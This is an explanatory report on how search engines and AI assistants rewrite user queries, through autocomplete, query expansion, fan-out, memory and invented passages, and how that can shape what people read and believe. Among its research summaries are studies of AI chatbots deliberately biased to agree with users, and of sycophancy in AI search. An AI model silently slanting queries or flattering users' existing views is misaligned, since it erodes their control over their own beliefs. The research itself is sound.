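# How AI query reformulation can shift user beliefs and information exposure

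## What query reformulation is and where it happens

Query reformulation is changing the wording of a search. People do it when a search fails and they try different words. Search engines have long done it too, by fixing spelling mistakes and matching synonyms. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in prose using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. They often search the web before answering, and according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites what the person typed before sending out a search. The wording of a search helps determine which pages come back, so changing it can alter what a person reads and perhaps what they believe.

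Suppose a person asks an assistant, "is caffeine bad for me?", and the assistant searches for "caffeine health risks". Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, used that search phrase and its opposite, "caffeine health benefits", in experiments on how search terms affect beliefs.

This report calls the person's own words the request and the string sent to the search system the query. Companies' own documents tend to use "query" for both. The search system retrieves pages that match the query and ranks them. On a traditional search engine, the person then gets a list of links and chooses which to open. With an assistant, the language model first reads the retrieved material and writes an answer from it, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The person then reads the answer, which may change what they believe,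 such as how worried they are about coffee.

Information exposure means the set of pages, claims and viewpoints that reach a person or the model answering them. With an assistant, exposure happens in two stages, as the model receives the pages and then gives the person a few paragraphs and some links. If no page about the benefits of caffeine reaches the model, it can still mention those benefits from its training, but it has no retrieved pages to cite for them.

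In the caffeine case, "Is caffeine bad for me?" suggests a little worry, but the answer could still be "no". "Caffeine health risks" is a request for a list of risks that presumes they exist, which makes it a directional query, one that presumes one side of a question. It also drops the word "me", and with it the hint that the answer might depend on who is asking. A more balanced query was possible, such as "caffeine health benefits and risks", which Leung and Urminsky used as their broad search term.

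### Which changes people can see and refuse

A search suggestion is a visible reformulation that the system offers and the person may accept or ignore. In silent rewriting, the system changes the person's request without showing them the change or asking. Many features fall between these two, and can be compared by whether the person sees the new wording and whether they can refuse it. Both matter for epistemic autonomy, which is a person's control over what they ask, what they consult and how they form beliefs.

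| Kind of change | Does the person see it? | Can the person refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Yes, while typing | Yes, by typing on |
| Related questions beside the results | Yes | Yes, by not clicking |
| "Did you mean" spelling offer | Yes | Yes, it needs a click to take effect |
| Automatic spelling correction | Yes, from a notice | Yes, but only afterwards |
| Query expansion and synonym matching | Barely | Partly, with quotation marks and similar tools |
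| Fan-out and other rewriting by assistants | Usually not | Rarely before the search runs |
| Rewriting of image prompts | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

Autocomplete is the list of predictions that drops down as someone types a query. Google bases these predictions on real searches and notes that users can still type a full query themselves. But Miller and Record stress in *Responsible epistemic technologies* that exposure to autocomplete is involuntary, because anyone who looks at the screen while typing will see the suggestions. Google lets people turn off only some predictions, such as personalised and trending ones. The related questions in Google's "People also ask" list are easier to ignore. They appear after a search has run, so they can influence only the next query.

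Google's spelling correction has two different defaults. When confidence in the intended word is fairly high, Google suggests it under "did you mean" and keeps the original query unless the user accepts the suggestion. When confidence is very high, it immediately shows results for the corrected spelling, tells the user about the change and lets them return to the original. The user sees the correction in both cases, but in the second they have to act to keep their own words.

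With query expansion the person loses sight of most of the process. Expansion means adding words or invented text to a query so that it matches more relevant pages. (The invented text can be a whole imaginary document, which a language model writes so that the search system can look for real pages resembling it.) Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, give a simple formula for the basic operation:

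Expanded query = (Q − T″) ∪ T′

Q is the set of original words, T″ the common words that the system discards, and T′ the words it adds. For the caffeine request, Q is {is, caffeine, bad, for, me}. A system might discard "is", "for" and "me", then add "health", "risks" and "effects", which leaves {caffeine, bad, health, risks, effects}. Li and colleagues note that the formula is a simplification, because real systems also give some words more weight than others. They say the main difficulty is choosing T′, which has to bring in more relevant pages without distorting what the person meant. The word "me" can be dropped without anybody deciding that it should be, because it is on the list of words too common to be worth searching for.

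Synonym matching has much the same effect for the person searching. In the example from Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, a search for "change laptop brightness" finds a manufacturer's page that has "adjust laptop brightness" instead. Google's "About this result" panel may show that a page contains terms related to the search, as when a search for jogging shoes turns up a page about running shoes. The panel covers one result at a time and is available only after the search. Google also concedes that a term it treats as related is sometimes unrelated in context. Users who know about quotation marks and minus signs can use them to regain some control over the exact words.

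Fan-out splits one request into several queries and combines the results. Google gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn" at the same time. The first query assumes herbicides and the second rules them out, so a set of queries can be balanced even when individual queries are not. Similarly, someone who saw only the query "caffeine health risks" would misjudge an assistant that also searched for "caffeine health benefits". The user normally sees the answer and its links. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users how to open the sources and how to manage location sharing, which can affect how a query is rewritten, but it doesn't describe any step where they approve a query before it is sent.

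Outside search, several image generators also rewrite what people type, and their makers have documented this unusually openly. OpenAI's *Image generation* gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which doesn't specify which animal has the scarf. In the revised prompt, the otter has it. The revision also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style should be heartwarming.

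These services also differ in whether developers can see a rewritten prompt and whether they can turn rewriting off. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which Microsoft retired in March 2026, returned the rewritten prompt to developers, but according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, they could not turn rewriting off. Google's Imagen lets developers turn off its rewriter, which is on by default for some versions. But according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, it returns the rewritten prompt only when the original is under 30 words, so developers cannot read the rewrite of a longer one. People who use a developer's app see the rewritten prompt only if the developer shows it to them.

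### Why systems change the wording

The simplest reason to reformulate queries is that people type very little. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) recounts that in a log of roughly 15 million searches on Microsoft's old MSN search engine, the average query was 2.4 words long and 90.3% were under five words. Queries this short leave much of the searcher's meaning unclear. Google gives the example of "football", which usually means American football in Chicago and soccer in London.

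People also use different words from the pages they need, a problem that researchers call vocabulary mismatch. A patient types "heart attack" where a medical article has "myocardial infarction", and a system that links the two can find the article, as Li and colleagues explain. Google's search tips recommend typing "headache" rather than "my head hurts", because medical sites use the former. "Caffeine health risks" is a competent rewrite in this respect, because health pages are more likely to contain "risks" than "bad for me". But the new wording also presumes that caffeine has risks, and it may be hard to fix the vocabulary without adding that presumption.

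Some reformulation corrects plain mistakes. Google says one in ten queries is misspelt, and research cited in *The Infinite Index* (2022) puts the share at 10 to 15%. Someone who types "average home coast" almost certainly means "cost", and few people would object to a system that assumes so.

Unlike a query typed into a traditional search box, a message in a conversation may depend on earlier ones. After asking about caffeine, a person might type "and when I'm pregnant?" Searching for those words alone would return pages about pregnancy in general. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines query rewriting as turning the latest message into an equivalent version that makes sense by itself. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) gives a rewriting model similar instructions: replace pronouns with what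 they refer to, fill in what the person left out, and follow changes of topic. Follow-up messages are fairly common. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with chatbots that can search the web, 22.4% of conversations had more than one turn.

Equivalence is the hardest part of that definition to satisfy. "Is caffeine safe during pregnancy" and "caffeine dangers in pregnancy" both make sense on their own, but neither is quite what the person typed, and the second presumes that caffeine is dangerous.

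Requests to assistants also tend to be longer than old search queries. Even simple factual lookups in *Search Arena* averaged 16.3 words. An assistant therefore has to cut words from a rambling request, whereas a search engine has to add them to a two-word query. Cutting can change a request more than it seems to, because some words matter far more than others. In "my doctor says two cups are fine but is caffeine bad for me?", for example, everything before "but" is easy to drop, even though it weighs against the worry.

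### Bias and the numbers used to measure it

A slant can come from the user as well as from the rewriting system. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour information that fits what one already believes, and Leung and Urminsky distinguish two forms of it. People may word their questions so that the answers are likely to agree with them. For example, someone who already suspects that coffee is harming them may type "caffeine health risks". People may also pay more attention to evidence they agree with when they see it. Rewriting changes the wording of a query, so it can pass along the user's slant, correct it, or introduce one where there was none. It does not directly affect attention, so, as Leung and Urminsky point out, a broader set of results may fail to change the mind of someone who reads only the results they agree with.

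Experiments on beliefs often report an effect size called d, or Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Imagine that one group reads search results about the benefits of caffeine and another reads results about its risks, and that everyone then rates caffeine from 1 (harmful) to 7 (healthy). The benefits group averages 4.4 and the risks group 3.6. Ratings within each group typically vary by about 1.6 points around the average (the standard deviation). Then

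d = (4.4 − 3.6) / 1.6 = 0.5

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the benefits group rate caffeine above the risks group's average. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different rating scales, but it also makes d depend on how much people disagree to begin with. The same gap of 0.8 points would give a d of 1 if the spread were only 0.8. d also doesn't measure how long a difference lasts.

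If the share of people who think caffeine is harmful goes from 40% to 50%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, which is the difference between the two figures. It has also risen by 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. These two descriptions differ more when the starting figure is small. For example, a move from 1% to 2% is a rise of one percentage point but a 100% increase.

Researchers have directly tested how queries affect beliefs, mostly on search engines. Leung and Urminsky swapped people's queries without telling them. Researchers have also directly recorded how assistants turn requests into queries. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed four assistants from request to answer, but they did not study how the answers affected users. For now, the claim that an assistant changes users' beliefs by silently rewriting their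 requests is largely an inference from combining these two kinds of evidence.

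## How suggestions and chat interfaces change what people ask

Autocomplete can change what people search for before they finish typing, because it suggests wordings while they are still working out what to ask. There is also some evidence that people word their requests differently when they type to a chatbot.

### How autocomplete builds its list

Suppose someone has typed "is caffeine" into a search engine. The engine first gathers possible completions, mostly from other people's queries, such as "is caffeine bad for you" or "is caffeine a drug". Next it ranks them. The simplest way is to count how many people have searched for each one, but Google also considers the person's language and location and whether interest in a topic has suddenly risen. The engine then removes completions that break its policies, such as hateful or sexually explicit ones, and displays the top few that remain.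 The process repeats with each new letter the person types.

*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) includes a short history of autocomplete. It is the US Senate testimony of Robert Epstein, a psychologist and persistent critic of Google, and contains a manuscript on search suggestions that he wrote with four colleagues. A Google engineer developed autocomplete in 2004 as an optional feature, and Google turned it on for everyone in 2008. Google cut the list on computers from ten suggestions to four in 2010 and went back to ten in October 2017, though it shows fewer on phones.

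Clicking a suggestion submits it as a query, so a popular wording can become more popular because it was suggested. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) describes the case of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who took legal action against Google in 2012 because its suggestions linked her name with escorts and prostitution. The press coverage led even more people to search for those words.

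Haak and Schaer also note that the filters address only individual harmful suggestions. If nine of the ten suggestions about caffeine concerned its dangers, each could pass the filters, but the list would still be lopsided. Users can report suggestions, but the participants in Information Matters' *users perspectives on content moderation of web search autocomplete suggestions* (2026) all agreed the reporting tools are hard to find. They also wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion.

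### What draws a click

Epstein and his colleagues ran four experiments in 2016 and 2017 to see which suggestions people choose. They recruited American voters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them mock lists of suggestions. Each list ended with an option to type something else.

In the first experiment, 609 people saw suggestions for Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, the 2016 vice-presidential candidates. One list for each man included his name with the word "scandal", and another list had "office" in the same place. "Scandal" got 41.6% of the clicks, about twice the 20% expected if people had chosen at random among the five options, and 5.8 times as many clicks as "office".

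Among undecided voters, that ratio was 14.8. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018), a white paper on the same research, states that negative terms can attract 10 to 15 times as many clicks as others. But the undecided voters clicked "scandal" 57 times and "office" only four times, so four more clicks on "office" would have halved the ratio. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,126 people and moved "scandal" around the list at random, it still received 45% of clicks, but the ratio for the whole sample fell to 2.6.

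Epstein attributes the pull of "scandal" to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad things than good ones. Curiosity may also play a part, since a scandal gives people more to find out than the office a politician holds. The third experiment made a better comparison, because the researchers chose words from a database that rates how pleasant, exciting and common each word is. They asked 542 people to imagine looking up Donald Trump's grandfather. "Suicide" drew 45% of clicks and the neutral or pleasant words about 10% each, although all the words were about equally exciting and common. But a hint that Trump's grandfather killed himself is also more surprising than the other suggestions, so curiosity may still explain some of the clicks.

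People's politics also affected which negative suggestions they clicked. In the second experiment, liberals clicked "Pence scandal" 48.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 30.0% of the time. Conservatives did the reverse, clicking the suggestion about Kaine, the Democrat, 51.0% of the time and the one about Pence 24.0% of the time. The same list therefore led people to different searches depending on what they already thought. This is confirmation bias in the choice of query, and it can occur even when the search engine is unbiased.

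The evidence on how a suggestion's position affects clicks is less consistent than Epstein's summary of it. In the second experiment, "scandal" got nearly half of the clicks at the top of the list and fewer lower down. In the fourth, which had 302 participants and lists of two, four or eight suggestions, a negative suggestion did worse at the top of the longer lists. It drew 8% of clicks at the top of an eight-item list but 23% on average across all positions.

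People also seem to pick suggestions to save effort. In the fourth experiment, 70% of people picked a suggestion rather than typing their own words when there were two suggestions, and 84% did when there were eight. With only three list lengths, this trend was not statistically significant. Epstein combines it with the falling share of clicks on the negative suggestion and concludes that four suggestions give a search engine the most control over what people search for. His own data suggest that two give the most control, since the negative suggestion got 51% of clicks in lists of two, 39% in lists of four and 23% in lists of eight.

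All these shares are probably higher than they would be in everyday searching, because participants had nothing to do but study the list and choose. Epstein cites an estimate that people click a suggestion in about 23% of real searches.

### From suggestions to votes

The final experiment tested whether suggestions could change votes. The researchers gave 340 Americans short biographies of Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, who competed to become prime minister of Australia in 2010, and asked which one they would vote for. They excluded anyone who knew much about either candidate. Most participants then saw one candidate's name in the search bar of a mock search engine, with four suggestions below it, and had to click one. A positive suggestion led to results that favoured the named candidate, and a negative suggestion led to results that favoured the opponent. A comparison group went straight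 to slanted results with no suggestions.

Everyone could reach the same 30 results, all links to real web pages, but the order ran from the pages most favourable to one candidate to those most favourable to the other. People had up to 15 minutes to read before saying again how they would vote.

Epstein measures the change with a figure that he calls vote manipulation power:

Vote manipulation power = (p′ − p) / p × 100

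Here p is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and p′ is the number afterwards. If support in a group of 100 goes from 50 to 67, the result is 34%, although only 17 more people support the candidate. In the table, a plus sign means a gain for the candidate in the search bar. For the group without suggestions, it means a gain for the candidate the results favoured. The last column converts the 2023 figures into votes, assuming an even split beforehand.

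| Suggestions | 2018 white paper (661 people) | 2023 manuscript (340 people) | Votes out of 100 after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +37.1% | +39.6% | 70 |
| Four positive | +35.6% | +48.9% | 74 |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% | −7.5% | 46 |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% | 30 |

Neither document explains why the number of participants differs. The dates suggest two separate runs, because the white paper's summary is dated 19 September 2017, the day data collection began according to the manuscript. If so, the broad pattern appeared in both.

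Positive suggestions added little or nothing to the effect of the slanted results. In 2018, people who saw the suggestions shifted slightly less than people who saw only the slanted results, and in 2023 they shifted somewhat more. Epstein describes the two groups as shifting similarly, which he had expected because both got the same results. The suggestions determined which set of results people read, but there is no clear sign that reading the suggestions themselves changed anyone's mind.

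The mixed list fits this account. The one negative suggestion among the four attracted 45.2% of the clicks, so nearly half the group read results against the named candidate and the rest read results in the candidate's favour. A weighted average of the gains and losses in the other groups would predict a rise of about 8%. The actual change was −7.5%, but neither figure would be easy to distinguish from zero in a group of 84 people.

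Comparing the mixed list with the all-positive one is the most useful way to judge what suppressing negative suggestions might achieve. The candidate ended up with 46 votes out of 100 with the negative suggestion and 74 without it. The corresponding figures from the white paper are 51 and 68. Removing one suggestion therefore gained the candidate 28 votes in 100 in one version and 17 in the other. This is a large effect, but it depends on how one-sided the results behind each suggestion were.

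### The claim of a 90/10 split

Epstein's best-known claim about suggestions is much bolder, that manipulating them could turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10. No group in either version came close. Going from 50 votes in 100 to 90 is a rise of 80%, and the largest rise in any group as a whole was 48.9%.

The claim of a 90 to 10 split depends on adding the results of separate groups. In 2018, Epstein and colleagues added the 35.6% gain from four positive suggestions to the 43.4% loss from four negative ones, and treated the total of 79% as a winning margin of nearly 80 points. But if the race starts even, each of those figures is already a winning margin. A candidate who gains 35.6% goes from 50 votes in 100 to about 68 and wins by about 36 points. The total of 79 is the difference between a candidate's margin when the search engine helps them and their margin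 when it harms them, so it can't be the margin in any one election.

The manuscript reaches the same conclusion with a different sum. It adds the 39.6% gain in the group with no suggestions to the 48.9% gain in the group with four positive ones, which makes 88.5%. This sum is harder to defend because both groups read results with the same slant. If a drug lowers temperatures by one degree in each of two groups of patients, adding the two results does not show that it lowers temperatures by two degrees.

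The error carries over into Epstein's estimate that biased suggestions might have shifted between 1.48 and 2 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He starts with 138.8 million voters and assumes that at least 20% were undecided six months before the election, that 60 to 80% of those used search engines to learn about it, and that 23% of these clicked on suggestions. That leaves between 3.7 and 5 million people. He then assumes that 40 in 100 would change sides, citing the group with four positive suggestions. But a rise of 48.9% from an even start is a net gain of about 24 people in 100. Correcting this lowers the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million votes, even if all his other assumptions hold, including that every other influence on voters cancels out.

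Zweig's *Watching the watchers* had criticised the same measure, which Epstein and Ronald Robertson used in their 2015 study of slanted search rankings. She objects that it adds up shifts towards opposing candidates, when a real manipulator would favour only one. In an even two-way race the measure equals the winning margin, as Epstein says. But the 2015 study also called it the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. The true proportion is about half that, because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes.

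She also warns against picking out the most dramatic subgroup, which is a risk in the suggestion experiment. Support among conservatives rose by 66.7% without suggestions and by 33.3% with four positive ones, while support among moderates rose by 13.3% and 54.5%. The two groups had read the same results, so these differences probably reflect chance in small samples, though Epstein takes them as evidence that some kinds of people are much easier to influence than others.

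### Objections to the experiment and Epstein's replies

People who know nothing about two foreign politicians will be swayed by almost any information about them. Zweig calculates that in Epstein and Robertson's experiment with Indian voters during a real election, slanted rankings shifted only 2 to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein replies that he chose Australian candidates because he needed undecided voters, who are also the people campaigns try to win over. He concedes that well-informed undecided voters are harder to influence. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on bias and sycophancy in AI search, also used an unfamiliar subject, ranked-choice voting, which it describes as a lesser-known policy. Experiments on unfamiliar subjects are good for detecting an effect but poor for estimating its size in a national election.

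The experiment also could not test Epstein's assumption that biased suggestions automatically produce biased results, because every negative suggestion led to results that put the pages most favorable to the opponent first. A real search for a politician's name and "scandal" might also find articles that defend the politician or show that the scandal was invented.

The Center for Data Innovation, responding to Epstein's claims about search results, argues that they are not the only influence on voters, citing a study in which 88% of American adults got news directly from news organisations. Epstein answers that rival campaigns can respond to each other's advertisements but nobody can respond to a search engine, and that a voter might see biased suggestions hundreds of times before an election. Repetition could well strengthen the effect, but it could also make people tired of the suggestions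 or more suspicious of them. An experiment with a single search can't show which.

Epstein has also claimed that the influence is invisible, writing in a 2018 ProMarket article that nobody was aware of the shift to 90/10. But according to the later manuscript, 37% of the participants who saw suggestions appeared to notice bias in the search results. Epstein argues that a search engine could hide this bias by occasionally including a result for the other side, which sharply reduced detection in his earlier experiments. He did not ask whether participants noticed bias in the suggestions themselves.

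### Accusations against Google

None of this shows that a search engine has manipulated its suggestions. According to *Search Engine Agendas* in Communications of the ACM, Epstein once admitted that there was no evidence of any search company trying to manipulate election-related rankings. By 2023 he was telling the Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton. The manuscript attached to that testimony is more careful and explicitly leaves open how favouritism in suggestions might arise.

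The accusation began with a video that the online news outlet SourceFed posted in June 2016. It showed that Google rarely offered negative suggestions about Clinton, while Bing and Yahoo offered many. In screenshots from that August, typing "hillary clinton is" into Yahoo produced ten negative suggestions, including "hillary clinton is a liar". Seven of Bing's eight suggestions were negative. Google offered only "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome".

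Google denied favouring any candidate and said that it does not show offensive or disparaging predictions alongside a person's name. Such a filter would explain both the difference between the search engines and the shortness of the list, without any political motive. Epstein counters that Google applied the rule inconsistently, and gives examples from July 2020 such as "trump is losing" and "trumpisanidiot". These examples are weak evidence of favouritism, because "trump is losing" may not count as disparaging and a name filter could easily miss a name inside a string of words without spaces.

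A similar argument broke out in July 2024, after a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania. Users complained that autocomplete did not suggest the assassination attempt. Google replied that autocomplete's protections against predictions about political violence were out of date. It blamed a bug for a separate failure to complete "president donald", and said the same bug affected searches for other presidents. In both 2016 and 2024, Google said its filters had changed what people saw. Screenshots of missing suggestions can't show whether a partisan decision or a clumsy filter caused the gap.

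### What audits of suggestions have found

Audits do better than screenshots because they collect suggestions systematically for many people. Haak and Schaer began with the names of 55 leading German politicians. They entered each name into Google, then the name followed by each letter of the alphabet, and then fed every suggestion back in as a new search, up to eight levels deep. Over two days in February 2022 this produced 21,407 suggestions. (They had to discard those for the former minister Gerd Müller, because most were about a footballer with the same name.)

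A program sorted the suggestions into three groups, which the researchers labelled political, personal and locations. They then checked whether the mix differed by a politician's gender, age, party or office, and found little bias of this kind. Gender accounted for 7.4% of the variation in the share of political suggestions. Women got more of them, although earlier audits had found the opposite. Unsurprisingly, serving ministers also got more political suggestions and fewer personal ones.

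The gender result is shaky. Its p-value was 0.045, so if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least this large 4.5% of the time. Haak and Schaer tested many characteristics against several outcomes, so a few results like this could easily be luck. The conflict with earlier audits may also come from differences in method. Those audits looked only at single-word suggestions in the first list shown, whereas Haak and Schaer included longer phrases and suggestions that users would see only after several more searches.

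This audit measured what suggestions were about, not whether they were flattering, so it doesn't settle the argument about Clinton and Trump. It also couldn't show why a difference exists. If people search for a politician's spouse more than for her policies, suggestions based on past queries will reflect that.

### Suggestions that widen a search

A suggestion can also bring up something the person had not considered. In *A Study on Understanding and Encouraging Alternative Information Search*, Pothirattanachaikul gives the example of someone who wants to lose weight and searches for "green tea extract". The results will mostly be positive about the extract, although some researchers doubt that it works. A question about exercise would serve the same goal but lead to different results. Earlier research suggests that people are likely to consider an alternative when someone asks them about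 it.

Google's "People also ask" box is an obvious place for such questions. Pothirattanachaikul built a mock search engine with a similar box above the results and ran two experiments with health questions. One varied whether the first answer people saw agreed or disagreed with what they already believed. The other placed a question about an alternative remedy first or fourth in the box, or left it out. People could ignore the box and go straight to the results, which made these experiments closer to everyday searching than Epstein's final experiment.

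### How people word requests to a chatbot

A chat interface can affect requests without suggesting any words. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this with 115 Americans, who researched a controversial question and wrote a short essay about it. The questions were about universal health care, student debt, and federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities.

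The researchers randomly assigned people to a conventional search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that cited its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents for each topic: 18 in favour, 20 against and nine neutral. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to stay neutral. Each person had to make at least three requests. Two researchers then classified the requests without knowing which system the person had used.

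The main measure was the percentage of a person's requests that leaned towards their existing view, minus the percentage that leaned against it. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities who asked about the benefits of funding them would be leaning towards their existing view. Someone who made three requests that leaned towards their view and two that leaned against it would score 20%.

The average surplus of confirming requests was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the plain chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that cited sources. Both chatbots' differences from the search engine were medium to large by the usual rule of thumb (d = 0.76 for the plain chatbot and 0.60 for the one that cited sources). In practice the differences are smaller than they sound, because chatbot users made only about 3.5 requests each, so a 15% surplus is roughly one extra confirming request for every two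 people.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write more expressively in conversation than in a search box, which gives them more opportunity to reveal their opinions. One participant complained at length that colleges were greedy before asking a question. Another replied to the chatbot as if it were a helpful person and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

But search engine users still showed bias in what they opened, clicking an average of 4.5 links that agreed with their views and 3.3 that disagreed. Chatbot users had no list of results to choose from, but they spent longer reading answers that agreed with their views (117 seconds, against 79 for answers that disagreed). Some of the difference between the systems may therefore come from where people express a preference, since the main measure captures only the wording of requests.

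The leaning requests did not measurably change attitudes. On a six-point scale, average attitudes moved by less than 0.1 points in every group. The essays were equally one-sided whichever system people had used. The only sign of polarisation came afterwards, when everyone read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point agreement scale, chatbot users rated the article that matched their view 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than the other, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. Trust ratings followed a similar but weaker pattern. However, participants rated the articles only once, after searching, so there are no earlier ratings to compare.

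In a second study, the researchers biased the chatbot by changing both its documents and its instructions. People's surplus of confirming requests was 42.9% with a chatbot that agreed with them, 15.6% with a neutral one and 12.3% with one that disagreed. The cleanest comparison is between the two biased chatbots, because the researchers recruited their users together, whereas the neutral chatbot's users were the 75 chatbot users from the first study. The difference between those two groups was very large (d = 1.19). The paper gives the number of participants as both 213 and 223, but its detailed breakdown adds up to 223.

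People wrote their first request before seeing any of the chatbot's answers, so its bias must have worked mainly through their later requests. An agreeable answer seems to have encouraged another question in the same direction. Attitudes also shifted slightly this time. Users of the agreeing chatbot moved 0.27 points towards their existing view, while users of the neutral one did not move, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Users of the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as noticeably more biased than the other group rated the neutral one.

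These were small studies with short sessions and a 2023 model. They also isolate what the person types, because the system that Sharma and colleagues describe ran the search on the person's own words without rewriting them.

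## How an assistant turns a request into search queries

Commercial assistants usually put a message through several steps before and after searching, unlike the chatbot in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Any of these steps can change which pages come back. A product may skip some of them or combine several in a single call to a language model. Companies document only parts of the process, so most of what is known about the details comes from research systems with published methods.

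### From a message to a first query

The assistant first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. Some questions don't need a search. In a podcast transcribed by Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director of Google's search engineering, agreed that a language model can name the capital of France from what it learned in training. If an assistant also answers "is caffeine bad for me?" from its training, no search query can slant the answer, but the person also gets no retrieved pages to check it against.

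If the message depends on earlier ones, the assistant fills in what is missing. After a question about caffeine, for example, "and when I'm pregnant?" becomes a question about caffeine during pregnancy. ChatGPT can also fill gaps with information from outside the conversation. When someone asks for good restaurants "near me", it may estimate their location from their internet address and search for "top restaurants San Francisco". With the memory feature on, it may also use facts saved from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, so a request for nearby restaurants they might like can become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

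Goodwin's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reports that OpenAI added memory to search in April 2025. Users can turn off saved memories in the settings. OpenAI says it does not give search providers the user's IP address or account information, but a provider can still learn something about the user from a query containing "vegan".

Memory can make a search more useful. If the person asking about caffeine had once mentioned a heart condition, for example, the assistant could use that fact to restore the personal context missing from the query. But the same fact could turn an open question into a search for "caffeine heart risks", and a saved preference for vegan food could send someone booking dinner for their meat-eating parents to a vegan restaurant. OpenAI's only example of memory in search concerns restaurants, so it is unclear how often saved facts affect searches about health or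 politics.

Next, the assistant compresses the request into keywords. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks, "what's the latest on the development of drugs that target CCR8 for cancer?" ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The year replaces "latest", which is sensible because many old pages are also labelled as the latest news. "Immunotherapy", treatment that works through the immune system, replaces "cancer". The researcher would probably approve of this informed guess, but someone new to the subject couldn't tell whether the new wording left anything out.

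### Adding text that a model invents

The effect of expanding a query depends on the type of search system. Keyword search scores a page by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. Vector search, also called dense retrieval, uses an encoder model to turn each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so the system returns the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

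Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, expanded queries by asking a language model to write a passage that answers the request. They showed it four examples first, then added its passage to the person's words:

Expanded query = (q repeated n times) + d′

Here q is the original query, d′ is the invented passage, and n is the number of copies of the query, normally 5. In keyword search, repeating a word increases its weight. "Is caffeine bad for me" would contribute "caffeine" five times, while a passage that mentioned anxiety twice would contribute "anxiety" twice. The query is repeated because the passage is much longer. *Ontology-Guided Query Expansion for Biomedical Document Retrieval using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the repetition stops the invented text from overwhelming what the person asked. For vector search, Wang and colleagues used one copy of the query.

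Researchers often judge such methods with a ranking score called nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On a standard set of web searches from 2019, keyword search scored 51.2 out of 100 with the original queries and 66.2 when Query2doc added its invented passages to them. With the passages alone, it scored 48.7, slightly worse than with the original queries.

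HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, works only with vector search. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, asked a language model for several invented passages, turned each into a vector and averaged them. One version also includes the original query in the average:

v = [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

The encoder f turns a text into a vector, d₁ to d_N are the N invented passages, and q is the query. The system then looks for real pages whose vectors are closest to v, the average of the passage and query vectors. With four passages, the person's query makes up only a fifth of that average, and another version of HyDE leaves it out completely.

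Averaging is easier to follow if each vector is a single number, from −1 for a text wholly about caffeine's benefits to +1 for one wholly about its harms. The request "is caffeine bad for me?" might score 0.2, since it shows a little worry. If four invented passages about harms each score 0.8, the average of all five is (4 × 0.8 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68, and the system looks for pages near 0.68 instead of 0.2. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none of which neatly represents harm or benefit, but the averaging works the same way.

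HyDE raised the score of one vector search system on the 2019 searches from 44.5 to 61.3 without extra training. The gain is large because an invented answer usually looks much more like a real answer than the question does.

### When the invented text is wrong

Both groups of researchers acknowledge that the passages can contain errors. When Wang and colleagues' system expanded a search for the singer of the theme song of the television series *Monk*, the passage said that the show had used "It's a Jungle Out There" since 2002. The song became the theme in the second season, in 2003. Gao and colleagues argue that turning a passage into a vector filters out details like this and keeps the general topic. The search also returns real pages, so the person sees the false date only if one of those pages repeats it.

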